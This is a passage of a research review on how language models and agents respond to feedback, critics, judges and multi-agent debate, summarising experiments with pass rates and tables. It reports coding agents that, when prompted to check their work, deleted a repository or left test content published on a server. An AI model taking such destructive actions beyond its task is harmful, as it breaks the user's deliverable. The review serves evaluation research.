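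The judge seems to have missed the same errors as the model it was judging. When Gemini 3 Flash itself judged Qwen's revisions, it recognised the repaired answer in 87.7% of cases where it could fix the error unaided, and in 72.2% of cases where it could do so only with feedback. An experiment with such a judge may therefore understate a critique's value most when the critique supplies something the model lacks.

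*RefineBench* covers a wider range of work, with 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items, and a response passes only if it satisfies all of them. When 34 models revised their work on their own, their pass rates changed by between −2.5 and +2.6 points over five turns. Telling models which items they had failed raised Claude Opus 4.1's pass rate from 18.7% to 98.4% and GPT-5's from 27.5% to 79.0%. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest models, reached only 30.1%.

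The marking criteria that helped Gemini 2.5 Pro so much contained an intermediate amount of information, because they did not identify which items the response had failed. The researchers also gave the criteria to Llama 3.1 70B.

| Model | First response | Alone, fifth turn | Given all the criteria | Told which items it failed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% |
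| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 75.8% | 94.7% |

Most of the gain came from learning what a good response should contain. In another test, models that received feedback on only half the checklist fixed those items well but still struggled with the rest, so flaws that a critic doesn't mention are likely to remain in the final work.

These conditions are close to ideal for a critique, because the feedback came from the same checklist used for grading. A critic writing its own comments might raise unimportant points or object to something that was already right. Some checklist items may also have given away part of the solution, because language models drafted most of the checklists from reference answers.

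### How much weight a model gives to disagreement

A model can give too much weight to criticism and still be too reluctant to change its answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured both tendencies in one experiment. They asked Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, 2,000 two-choice questions about the latitudes of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. In a second message, they told Gemma what another language model had answered and asked for its final answer.

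The adviser did not exist, which let the researchers choose its advice and its accuracy. They varied three things:

- whether Gemma could see its first answer or only "xx" in its place
- whether the adviser agreed, disagreed or gave no answer
- the adviser's stated accuracy, from 50% to 100% in steps of ten

Gemma answered every question in all 36 combinations. Nobody could run the test of hiding the first answer on people. The researchers also measured Gemma's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options, after adjusting those probabilities to match how often it was right.

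Gemma was much less likely to change its earlier answer when that answer was visible. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed 85.0% of hidden answers and 39.2% of visible ones. When the adviser gave no answer, Gemma changed some hidden answers but no visible ones. Showing Gemma its earlier answer also raised its confidence by about 21 percentage points, although the answer added no new information.

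Kumaran and colleagues tested several explanations for this bias. If the model were simply copying, it would keep any answer it was shown. To test this, they asked Gemma which of two numbers was even and displayed a wrong answer as its own. Gemma changed 74.5% of these planted answers, compared with 8.8% of its real ones. The bias persisted with made-up cities whose latitudes all appeared in the prompt, so it did not depend on recalling facts from training. It disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the first answer came from a different language model. Gemma then changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones.

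To work out how far Gemma should have moved, the researchers used Bayes' rule, which gives the correct change in a belief after new evidence. Suppose a model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees:

- Chance that the model is right and the adviser wrong: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24
- Chance that the model is wrong and the adviser right: 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14
- New confidence: 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.14) ≈ 63%

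The model in the example should lose about 17 points of confidence and keep its answer. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, disagreement moved its confidence on average 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule requires, while agreement moved it only about 1.1 times as far. A shift 2.58 times as large as it should be would lower the example model's confidence to about 37%, and it would switch answers.

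With two options, Bayes' rule also implies that a model should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Gemma switched far more readily when it could not see its first answer.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence below which a model should switch | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

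Advice that is right half the time on a two-choice question carries no information, so it should not change Gemma's answer. Gemma still usually followed such advice unless it was more than 77% confident in its own answer.

Seeing the first answer made Gemma more confident in it. After subtracting that boost, the researchers found that Gemma still gave opposing advice about twice its proper weight. The boost was larger than the overreaction, so after opposing advice Gemma was on average about nine points overconfident when the answer was visible and 30 points underconfident when it was hidden. Critics usually comment on work the model can still see, so ordinary critique is closer to the visible condition, where the two errors partly cancel.

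Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also favoured their own answers when those were visible. The researchers found that the first two also gave too much weight to disagreement, but they could not test o1-preview for this because OpenAI does not reveal its probabilities. A small DeepSeek model ignored the advice. The adviser never gave a reason for its answer, so the experiment measures how models respond to disagreement alone. An argument might have a different effect.

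### Correct feedback that models fail to use

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to give models the best possible feedback. After each wrong answer, the model received a message and tried again, for up to ten rounds. The simplest message said only that the answer was wrong. In a more detailed version, the model itself explained the error after seeing the correct answer and, where one existed, the full solution. In the most detailed version, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the explanation from the same information. A program masked the final answer if it appeared in the explanation.

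Better explanations helped considerably. When Llama 4 Maverick received GPT-4.1 mini's explanations, its final answers were correct on 73.3% of the problems from a difficult mathematics competition, 26.7 points more than with the bare verdict. The competition has only 30 problems, so the difference is eight problems. On expert-level science questions, the same model reached 96.5%, 10.6 points more than with the bare verdict.

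None of the models improved as much as the feedback should have allowed. Jiang and colleagues estimated the accuracy of an ideal model that used everything it was told, allowing for faulty feedback. Even the best models finished 15 to 25 points below that estimate on the mathematics competition and 3 to 8 points below it on the science questions. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. On multiple-choice questions, models could have tried each remaining option in turn, but they often kept returning to one or two options that the feedback had already ruled out.

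The researchers found that in most of the errors that survived every round, the feedback had been clear and accurate and the model had failed to act on it. Making the model's word choices more random and rejecting answers it had already tried both helped, but neither eliminated the failures. The model's confidence and its familiarity with the subject did not explain them, and different models got stuck on different questions. Some of the failures may reflect limited ability, since a model can receive a correct explanation and still be unable to carry out the next step. Only wrong answers received feedback, so the experiment could not show whether feedback harms right ones.

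Agents may repeat a mistake partly because it stays in their record. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied six small models working as agents that call tools. After a call failed, the record contained both the call and the error message, and all six models became more likely to write the same call again. With randomness turned off, they repeated it exactly in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the text of the failed call in the record, whatever the message after it said. The models could sometimes use the error message, but their tendency to copy the call was much stronger. If this is right, removing the failed call from the record might help these agents more than a clearer error message would.

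A model can both over-react and under-react to feedback, because it can change its answer without using what the feedback says. The chemistry model often changed its answer when told it was wrong, but rarely arrived at the right one.

### Which human patterns also appear in models

The clearest similarity between people and models is that both do better when feedback explains how to correct a mistake. The evidence for models is stronger in one respect, because researchers changed the feedback and kept the tasks the same, while Kluger and DeNisi mostly had to compare separate experiments. It is also narrower, because the models only had to follow instructions to revise an answer the critic had just corrected. None of these experiments gave the model a new problem, although teachers usually hope feedback will help a student do better on the next one.

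Clear goals helped people, and the *RefineBench* criteria helped models in a similar way. The similarity may be partly coincidental, because a goal can make a person try harder as well as tell them what to aim for, whereas the criteria may have helped simply by supplying missing information.

The similarity is weaker for discouragement. People did worse after feedback meant to discourage them, but on average a plain report of failure affected them no differently from a report of success. The model in the chemistry experiment lost accuracy even though the messages it received were plain reports of failure. The firmer messages did more damage than the mild one, but they made a stronger claim about the answer as well as sounding harsher. A test of discouragement would need to give the same true information in kind and harsh wording, and none of these experiments did. Borges and colleagues list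 whether feedback is positive or negative among ten features that might affect a model's response, and call the influence of all ten conjecture.

The effect of praise is also untested. Telling the chemistry model that its answer was correct raised accuracy by less than one point compared with a neutral review, but that message confirmed an answer, whereas praise for people is often about the person.

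The evidence on task difficulty is mixed. Feedback had almost no average effect on people doing complex tasks. Models in *Feedback Friction* seemed to show a similar pattern, falling furthest below their target on some of the hardest tasks, but detailed explanations also brought some of their largest gains there. Easy tasks leave little room for improvement, so the size of a gain is a weak measure of how well a model uses feedback. The smallest models in *RefineBench* had weak results, a little like people facing an unfamiliar task, who also gained less. But in the experiment with planted errors, the smaller model used a full correction almost as well as the larger one.

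People also responded somewhat better to feedback delivered by a computer. Borges and colleagues point out that a language model can tell who is speaking only from the text it receives. Gemma took account of its adviser's stated accuracy, and the chemistry model gave way slightly less often to a message citing "an evaluator" than to one that directly said it was wrong, although the two messages differed in other ways. None of the experiments attributed the same criticism to a person in one case and a program in another.

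Other parts of the human research have no obvious counterpart in models. Borges and colleagues omitted emotions, competing motives, a sense of control and attention to the self from their framework because they considered them inapplicable to the models of the time. They did not test this design judgement.

### Similar behaviour without a known common cause

Kluger and DeNisi attributed much of the harm in people to attention to the self, but they did not measure that attention, and none of the experiments on models measured anything equivalent. A model and a person may both do worse after criticism for unrelated reasons.

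Researchers have proposed several explanations specific to models. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may teach models to defer to others, a tendency known as sycophancy. They doubt that this is the whole explanation, because a deferential model should also give too much weight to agreement, and Gemma hardly did. Aneesh and colleagues hypothesize that their chemistry model never learned when to revise. Only 11% of the worked examples it imitated contained a phrase such as "wait" or "let me reconsider". Telling the model it was wrong made such phrases much more common in its reasoning, but its answers got worse. A third possibility is the copying found in small agents, which requires no response to criticism.

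Gemma's tendency to keep its own answers is the result that most resembles a concern with the self, since it disappeared when the answer was another model's. But the human theory is about thoughts of the self that distract from the task, which is a different effect from keeping an answer. Gemma may simply have learned from human writing that speakers tend to stand by what they have said.

A more direct test would compare criticism of an answer with criticism of the model that gave it, keeping the facts the same and using both right and wrong answers. If criticism of the model did more damage, models' behaviour would more closely resemble people's, but the cause would still be unknown.

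## Experiments with a separate critic checking an agent's work

A critic can step in at any point while an agent is working or wait until it has finished, so it has more ways to help or harm than it does with a single answer. In February 2026, Vasudev and colleagues reported that a critic that was very good at predicting failure cut one agent's success rate by more than 25 percentage points when it interrupted the agent's work. By contrast, in October, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* that a separate critic that reviewed finished work raised average accuracy in every version they tried.

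### Interrupting an agent in mid-task

The critic in the February experiments was a small model with 0.6 billion parameters. Vasudev and colleagues trained it on 7,636 steps from recorded runs, labelling each step by whether the run eventually succeeded. On 1,372 steps from tasks outside its training data, the critic reached an AUROC of 0.94. This means that, given one random step from a failed run and one from a successful run, it had a 94% chance of assigning the higher risk of failure to the step from the failed run. Guessing would score 0.5.

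A high AUROC does not show that the critic can find the mistake, because every step of a failed run had the same label, including steps where the agent did nothing wrong. The score also does not show that the agent will do better after a warning.

When the critic estimated the risk of failure at above 60%, the system stepped in, up to three times per task. It either undid the agent's last action or added a warning that the critic "predicts this action may lead to task failure". The researchers tested each method with the critic's raw estimates and with estimates corrected for overconfidence, for four versions in total. They used three sets of tasks: HotPotQA (factual questions that combine several pieces of information), GAIA (assistant tasks that need web browsing and other tools) and ALFWorld (simulated household chores). The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points,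 for the best and worst of the four versions.

| Tasks | Agent | Success alone | Best version | Worst version |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | −2.3 | −7.3 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 0.0 | −3.6 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | −25.5 | −29.3 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | −4.4 | −10.0 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | −3.3 | −11.1 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | −30.0 | −34.5 |
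| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | +2.8 | +1.1 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | +1.1 | −1.3 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | +0.5 | −0.8 |

MiniMax's losses are far too large to be chance. Many of the other losses could be chance, because the GAIA test had only 30 tasks and could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more. The 2.8-point gain on ALFWorld was statistically significant, but the researchers treat it as evidence of the effect's direction rather than a precise estimate of its size.

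Much of MiniMax's collapse came from runs that never produced an answer, which rose from 3.3% to 46.1% of its runs on HotPotQA. A run by Qwen shows how this can happen. Asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in the film *Scream 2*, Qwen had the right answer immediately, but the critic objected, so Qwen started a search. The search prompted another objection, and the cycle continued until Qwen ran out of steps. Agents could normally take only 15 actions per task, so a higher limit might have reduced the damage.

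### Why accurate prediction did not help

To find the cause of the losses, Vasudev and colleagues changed one part of the system at a time. For Qwen on HotPotQA, they compared the critic with simpler rules for when to undo an action.

| When the system stepped in | Success rate |
|---|---:|
| Never | 57.0% |
| At a random 20% of steps | 48.3% |
| At a random 50% of steps | 41.7% |
| At random steps, as often as the critic would | 49.0% |
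| Only after step 5 | 53.0% |
| When the critic put the risk above 60% | 51.0% |
| When the critic put the risk above 70% | 54.0% |

The critic did only two points better than random interruptions at the same rate, which suggests that most of the harm came from the interruptions themselves. A larger, 14-billion-parameter critic was no better at predicting failure.

The researchers traced every loss they examined to an interruption in the agent's first two steps, in runs where it would otherwise have succeeded almost immediately. In one run, Qwen correctly identified a Cantonese slang term as "gweilo", but after three interruptions it returned Chinese characters instead of the English spelling and failed. The researchers advise against interrupting the agent during its first two steps.

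Their own results only partly support this advice. When the critic stepped in only after step 5, Qwen still finished four points below its normal score, though that gap is small enough to be chance. On ALFWorld, interrupting only late in the task removed the benefit. Qwen's success rate was 4.3% when the critic undid actions and 5.8% when it gave warnings, compared with 5.8% without the critic and as much as 8.6% when warnings could come at any step. A rule that protects quick answers to factual questions may therefore miss the best chance to help with household chores.

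Replacing the standard warning with a more detailed message about the flagged action, written by the agent's own model, helped Qwen but hurt MiniMax. Qwen's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it achieved without the critic, while MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. The template for these messages begins with "STOP" and gives a predicted probability of failure, so they may also have been more forceful than the standard warning.

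Another test removed the text of the warning. The warning method does nothing except add this text, so removing it should leave the agent's score unchanged, but Qwen scored 52.0%, five points below its score alone. If nothing else differed, gaps of about five points can arise by chance, and the smaller losses in these tests are weak evidence of harm.

According to the earlier estimates, even perfect prediction of failure would have helped only modestly, and less than always choosing the better of two complete runs. But the critic didn't judge complete runs reliably either. When one run of a task had succeeded and another had failed, it picked the successful one in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen.

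### Testing a critic before deployment

Vasudev and colleagues ran their recommended pilot test, which applies the threshold from "The arithmetic of when critique pays", on 50 ALFWorld tasks. Without the critic, Qwen failed 89% of them. The critic recovered about 12% of the failures (r) and disrupted about 56% of the successes (h).

- Threshold: 0.56 ÷ (0.12 + 0.56) ≈ 82%
- Expected change: 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 ≈ +4.5 points

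The failure rate was above the threshold, so the pilot predicted a gain. On the full set of 202 tasks, all four versions improved Qwen's success rate by 1.1 to 2.8 points.

The pilot predicted the size of the gain much less accurately. Qwen alone succeeded on only 5.8% of the full set. At that baseline, the pilot's two rates imply a gain of about eight points, roughly three times the best gain observed. The rates evidently differed between the pilot and the full set, even within the same benchmark. The researchers warn against using rates from one kind of task to make decisions about another.

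The prediction also rested on only about five recovered tasks and three disrupted ones. If the true recovery rate were 6% instead of 12%, the threshold would rise to 90% and the prediction would reverse. A 50-task pilot can detect a collapse like MiniMax's much more easily than it can confirm a small benefit, because a loss of 25 points would mean 12 or 13 fewer completed tasks.

The paper's separate counts for HotPotQA and GAIA show more recoveries than disruptions for both Qwen and GLM, but neither agent improved on either benchmark. This mismatch makes the counts less reliable evidence than the success rates.

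### Reviewing finished work

Zhang and colleagues compared 17 ways of checking an agent's work, using seven coding models. Some designs told the agent at the start to test its work, some reminded it while it was working, and some made it check again when it tried to finish. The other four gave the work to a separate reviewer. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench, where agents do command-line jobs such as setting up a server, and SWE-bench Verified, where they fix reported bugs in real software. Without any added checking, the agents solved an average of 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. The table shows the range of average changes for each kind of design, in percentage points.

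| Kind of checking | Designs | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | Cost, compared with no added checking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Instructions at the start | 2 | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93–1.08 times |
| Reminders during the work | 3 | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85–1.12 times |
| Self-check at the end | 8 | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | up to 1.76 times |
| Separate reviewer | 4 | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.25 times |

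The same inexpensive model, Qwen3.7-Plus, reviewed the work of all seven agents. It started without the agent's working context and received the task and the agent's changes. In two of the designs, it also received a full record of the agent's work, which did not consistently help and raised the cost of the reviewer by 29% to 43%. The reviewer could run the software and write its own tests, but had instructions not to alter the agent's work. If it found a problem, the agent received its findings and revised once, and the system accepted the revision without another review.

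In one run, MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a pattern that finds dates in log lines containing an internet address. It tested the pattern and declared the job done. The reviewer tried a line in which the date came before the address, and the pattern missed the date. The agent then fixed the pattern and passed the official test. In a run without the reviewer, the agent made the same mistake and never found it.

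Some self-checking designs help show how much of the gain came from findings like this. In these designs, when the agent tried to finish, the system told it that an automated check had found the task incomplete, although no check had taken place. The chemistry model described earlier lost accuracy after similar unfounded verdicts, but the coding agents gained an average of 2.1 to 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench and 4.1 to 6.2 on SWE-bench Verified, perhaps because they could run their work and see whether anything was wrong.

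On SWE-bench Verified, the best of these empty rejections produced a gain of 6.2 points, close to the best reviewer's 6.6, so much of the reviewer's benefit there could have come from making the agent do more work. The reviewer had a clearer advantage on Terminal-Bench, where it produced a gain of 9.5 points, compared with 6.0 for the rejections. The reviewer was also much cheaper on both benchmarks, since the rejections raised costs by about half or more.

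The way Zhang and colleagues chose their tasks may have inflated all the gains. They adjusted the SWE-bench set after seeing how agents did without added checking, partly to include tasks with room for improvement. An agent can fail such a task through bad luck and succeed on the next try without help. If the same runs also served as the baseline, every design would look better than it was. This bias would not explain the reviewer's advantage over the other designs.

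The researchers also had people compare finished games, graphics and small applications without knowing which had been checked. Scores are the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost. The separate reviewers scored 13.2 to 23.8 points, while initial instructions and reminders each scored −3.2. Much of the reviewers' advantage came from one agent, Qwen3.8-Max, which scored 71 to 92 points. The other six agents averaged between about 4 and 13 points, depending on the design.

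### How often checking lowered accuracy

Some of the individual results behind the averages are negative. Zhang and colleagues report 238 results, one for each combination of design, agent and coding benchmark, but do not count the negative ones, so the following tally is this reference's own.

| Kind of checking | Results | Negative | Exactly zero | Largest loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Instructions at the start | 28 | 9 (32%) | 3 | 8.3 points |
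| Reminders during the work | 42 | 11 (26%) | 6 | 4.6 points |
| Self-check at the end | 112 | 27 (24%) | 13 | 10.7 points |
| Separate reviewer | 56 | 5 (9%) | 6 | 3.4 points |
| All designs | 238 | 52 (22%) | 28 | 10.7 points |

These shares do not mean that 22% of the designs do harm. Each result comes from three attempts at each of roughly 30 tasks, so one attempt that goes the other way changes the result by just over one percentage point. In 29 of the 52 negative results, the loss is only one or two attempts. A design with no effect would come out negative slightly less than half the time, so the overall pattern is better than chance.

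The results are also not independent, because nearly all the designs for a given agent and benchmark share the same baseline, and a lucky baseline makes all of them look worse. Kimi-K2.7-Code alone accounts for 19 of the 52 negative results, 11 of them on Terminal-Bench. Kimi may respond poorly to checking, or its baseline may have been unusually good. The separate reviewers still raised its accuracy on SWE-bench Verified by 13.8 to 20.7 points.

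Feedback to people had a negative effect in more than 38% of comparisons. That figure covers hundreds of separate experiments with different participants and tasks, so the lower share here is not evidence that coding agents respond better to criticism than people do.

### When checking broke the work

Zhang and colleagues describe four runs in which an agent with added checking failed a task it had completed without the checking. In two of them, testing damaged the work. Both involved a server that had to publish two versions of a website from a code repository. Qwen3.7-Max, which was told to test its work, deleted the repository to prepare for another test. This also removed the script that published the site, and the agent's attempt to rebuild everything failed. Kimi had apparently finished the same task when the system told it to check again. Kimi then published test content to both versions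 of the site and left it there.

In the other two runs, the agent checked the wrong thing. Kimi had to fix the layout of a document by swapping words for approved synonyms. After reminders to test its changes, it confirmed that the document compiled without layout warnings, but missed that some of its substitutions broke the rules. DeepSeek V4-Flash had to speed up a database query. It confirmed that the new version gave the same output and ran in 0.76 seconds instead of four minutes, then stopped. The official test required an even faster query. In its run without reminders, the agent had achieved this by trying several alternatives.

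Each case compares only two runs, so the added checking may not have caused every failure. The evidence is strongest for the damaged server, where the records show that the agents' tests changed the work the agents were supposed to deliver. A separate reviewer that cannot alter the work avoids this danger during the review, but the agent can still break something when it responds to the critique.

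### Does the timing matter?

The two studies reached very different results even though their agents failed at similar rates. The agents in the February study failed 30% to 43% of HotPotQA questions, while those in the October study failed an average of 45% of Terminal-Bench tasks and 29% of SWE-bench tasks. The proportions of failures that critique could fix and successes it could disrupt were therefore roughly the same in both studies, so the recovery and disruption rates must have differed.

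One reason for a critic to wait before objecting is that agents often correct their own mistakes. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors in recorded runs of agents that used websites and desktop software. The agents recovered from 725 of them without help, typically within two or three steps. A critic that objects to every error immediately will often interrupt an agent that was about to fix it. But waiting is risky when the error persists. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, and only about 20% when they recovered from none or only some. The researchers analysed existing recordings, so they could not measure what an interruption would have done.

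This also makes recovery after an interruption weak evidence that the interruption worked. *Wink* (2026) reports a 90.93% recovery rate in runs where its system sent a coding agent a single correction mid-task. A language model judged recovery partly from the 15 steps after the correction, and many agents could have recovered on their own in that many steps.

Mid-task advice can still help a great deal. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) had a critic advise six coding agents every five or ten steps, and success on SWE-bench Verified rose by 5.6 to 16.0 points. The critic did not intervene during the agent's first few steps, where the February study found the harm. It gave general guidance, such as pointing out that the agent was repeating a failed command, and left the agent to choose its next action.

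Zhang and colleagues tested timing directly, but only for agents checking their own work. In some designs, the agent was told to recheck its work when 80% of the time limit had passed, if it had not already tried to finish. This raised the average gain from 4.1 to 4.8 points on Terminal-Bench and turned a loss of 0.3 points into a gain of 4.1 on SWE-bench Verified. Late criticism can leave too little time for a repair. In one run, the separate reviewer correctly found that a program did not clean up after a cancelled job, but the agent reached its 45-minute limit before finishing the fix.

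Timing is a plausible explanation for the opposite results, but so are the differences in what the critics did. None of these researchers gave an agent the same critic's findings mid-task in some runs and at the end in others, so their experiments cannot separate the two explanations.

### Critics that can run tests

The February critic could only read the agent's record, while the October reviewer could try out the work. Judging a coding run from its record is hard. Hu and Chong (2026), in *SWE-CRITIX*, asked an open model whether agents had fixed the bugs they were working on. Without special training, the model recognised only 51 of 14,704 failed runs. After training, it caught 64% of failed runs and wrongly rejected about 15% of successful ones. For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, only about half of this critic's objections would be correct. Hu and Chong leave testing whether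 its comments help an agent to future work.

Running a test gives firmer evidence, provided the test checks the right thing. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ExecCritic*, isolated the quality of the test by keeping the agent that repaired the bugs the same. Their system worked in four steps:

1. A separate agent read the bug report and the faulty code, but not the proposed fix, and wrote a test.
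2. The system accepted the test only if the faulty code failed it, then locked it so that the repair agent could not change it.
3. The repair agent's first fix went through the test. If it passed, the system submitted it.
4. If it failed, the repair agent saw the output and could revise the fix up to five times, or submit it anyway.

The researchers measured how often each source produced a valid test, meaning one that the faulty code failed and a known correct fix passed. They then compared success rates on SWE-bench Verified for two repair agents, an ordinary Qwen model and a version further trained to use test results.

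| Source of the test | Valid tests | Ordinary repair agent | Trained repair agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No test | – | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Same Qwen model, untrained | 22.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Same Qwen model, trained to write tests | 62.2% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 87.8% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Official tests, normally hidden | – | 69.4% | 77.6% |

Each repair agent's success rate fell by almost four points when most of the tests were invalid, and rose when the tests were better. A first fix that passes is submitted unchanged, so a bad test can lower the success rate only by rejecting a correct fix, which the agent then replaces with a wrong one.

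This is the clearest evidence here that a critic's quality can determine whether it helps or harms. It also qualifies the February study's conclusion that a better predictor would have made little difference. The critic in that study could only signal a problem, while a test also shows the agent what went wrong. But Tao and colleagues did not compare a critic that runs tests with an equally accurate one that only reads, and they note that their full system used more computation than the repair agent alone.

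### What the critic tells the agent

A generic warning leaves the agent to guess what is wrong. In the previous section's experiments, more informative feedback usually led to better corrections, and the work on agents suggests the same. A language model judged only 29% of the comments from Gandhi and colleagues' critic both correct and specific. Another 53% pointed in the right direction but were too vague, and 18% recommended the wrong steps. Gandhi and colleagues then trained the critic a second time to make its guidance more accurate and clearer. It still stepped in at the same intervals, and the agents gained a further 0.6 to 5.0 points.

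Even a very small critic may be useful if it learns when not to intervene. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When and How to Intervene*, trained critics with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters to check each action before the agent carried it out. The smaller one was the same size as the February critic, but its training data was labelled differently. The researchers used records of what happened after each action to label whether intervening was likely to help, rather than labelling every step of a failed run as a failure. When the critic objected, it described the problem and suggested a small correction. Task completion improved by up to 14% on 50 bug-fixing tasks, which is at most seven tasks. The result suggests that a critic can check actions from the start without doing harm, but the experiment changed both when the critic intervened and what feedback it gave, so it doesn't show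 which mattered more.

The best critique also depends on the agent that receives it. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) compared critics on open-ended writing tasks while keeping the revising model the same. A larger critic did not always produce more useful feedback, and some models followed its comments less faithfully than a smaller critic's. A comment can identify a real weakness and still be too abstract or difficult for the recipient to act on.

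Fixing one error may not be enough for an agent to succeed. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) describes how the agent has to see the error, act on it and fix it, and the rest of the run then has to reach a correct result. On SQuAD, a reading test, 98.7% of the failures that feedback rescued were violations of a format or interface rule. In those cases the agents were responding to a visible signal of something they could fix, which is much easier than discovering that an acceptable-looking answer is wrong.

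### Stronger and newer agents

The agents in the October study were mostly newer than those in the February one, and may have been better at using criticism. MiniMax-M2.1 had by far the largest losses from interruptions, while its successor, MiniMax-M2.5, improved with all four kinds of reviewer on both coding benchmarks. The change of model may not explain this difference, because the tasks, the critic and the timing changed too. Within the February study, larger models were not consistently more robust than smaller ones.

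Stronger agents may also need less help. In the recordings that Duan and colleagues studied, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64.4% of its errors, compared with 43.8% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same tasks. If this trend continues, a critic that objects to every visible error will interrupt more and more recoveries.

None of these experiments used the leading models of December 2026. The closest is a test by Tao and colleagues of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which repaired bugs and, in separate runs, wrote the tests. Feedback from those tests raised its success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 81.5% to 85.7%, so critique can still help an agent that fails fewer than one task in five. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the same kind of feedback raised the rate only from 61.6% to 62.3%, while feedback from the official tests raised it to 73.4%. The agent could evidently use good feedback, but its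 own tests did not provide enough of it. The researchers suggest that those tests covered too little of what each task required. A typical Pro task has three official tests for the requested change, compared with one for Verified, while each test-writing run concentrated on a single behaviour.

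## Experiments in which several models criticise one another

In multi-agent debate, several models each act as both policy and critic. A typical debate has four steps:

1. Each model answers the question alone.
2. Each model receives the answers of the others, its peers, usually with their reasoning.
3. Each model keeps or revises its own answer. Steps 2 and 3 may repeat for several rounds.
4. The most common final answer becomes the group's answer.

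The models are often copies of the same model, and their answers differ because each word is chosen with some randomness. Developers could instead hold the vote straight after step 1, so debate is worth the extra computation only if it gives better answers than that vote.

### Debate against a plain vote

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) compared the votes of ten groups of three agents before and after two rounds of debate. The agents were drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Working alone, GPT-4o-mini was the most accurate of the three models and Mistral-7B the least. Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and question set, including all ten on common-sense questions.

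| Group | Common sense | General knowledge | School arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two GPT, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| One GPT, two Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |

The group of two Llamas and one Mistral gives the best evidence that debate can do harm even when stronger models are in the majority. The losses with two GPTs were small enough to be due to chance.

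In many groups, accuracy kept falling from round to round, and more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Models were most likely to abandon a right answer when no peer shared it, which Wynn and colleagues interpret as social influence. But when no peer shares a right answer, the question is often hard, and the model might have changed its answer anyway. The experiment had no second-attempt control, in which models reconsider without seeing their peers' answers. Telling the models that only correct answers would earn a payoff did not significantly reduce the number of right answers they abandoned.

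### Debate against reconsidering alone

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, included that control and added another. They ran groups of ten copies of a small model for three rounds under three conditions. In the debate condition, each copy saw its peers' answers and reasoning. In the second, it saw only its own previous answer. In the third, it saw solutions to unrelated problems instead of its peers' solutions. All three conditions ended with a vote. The questions were arithmetic problems with unusually large numbers and university-level multiple-choice questions in subjects such as physics and accounting.

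| Questions | Model | Debate | Unrelated solutions | Reconsidering alone |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Arithmetic | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Arithmetic | Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Arithmetic | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Multiple choice | Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Multiple choice | Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Multiple choice | Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

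Reconsidering alone scored higher than debate in all six rows, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens, mostly because each copy read nine other solutions.

Ministral did worst. In the last round of the arithmetic debates, its copies abandoned 70% of their right answers and corrected only 11% of their wrong ones. For 96% of the problems that Ministral solved by reconsidering alone but not by debating, at least one copy had already answered correctly before the debate began.

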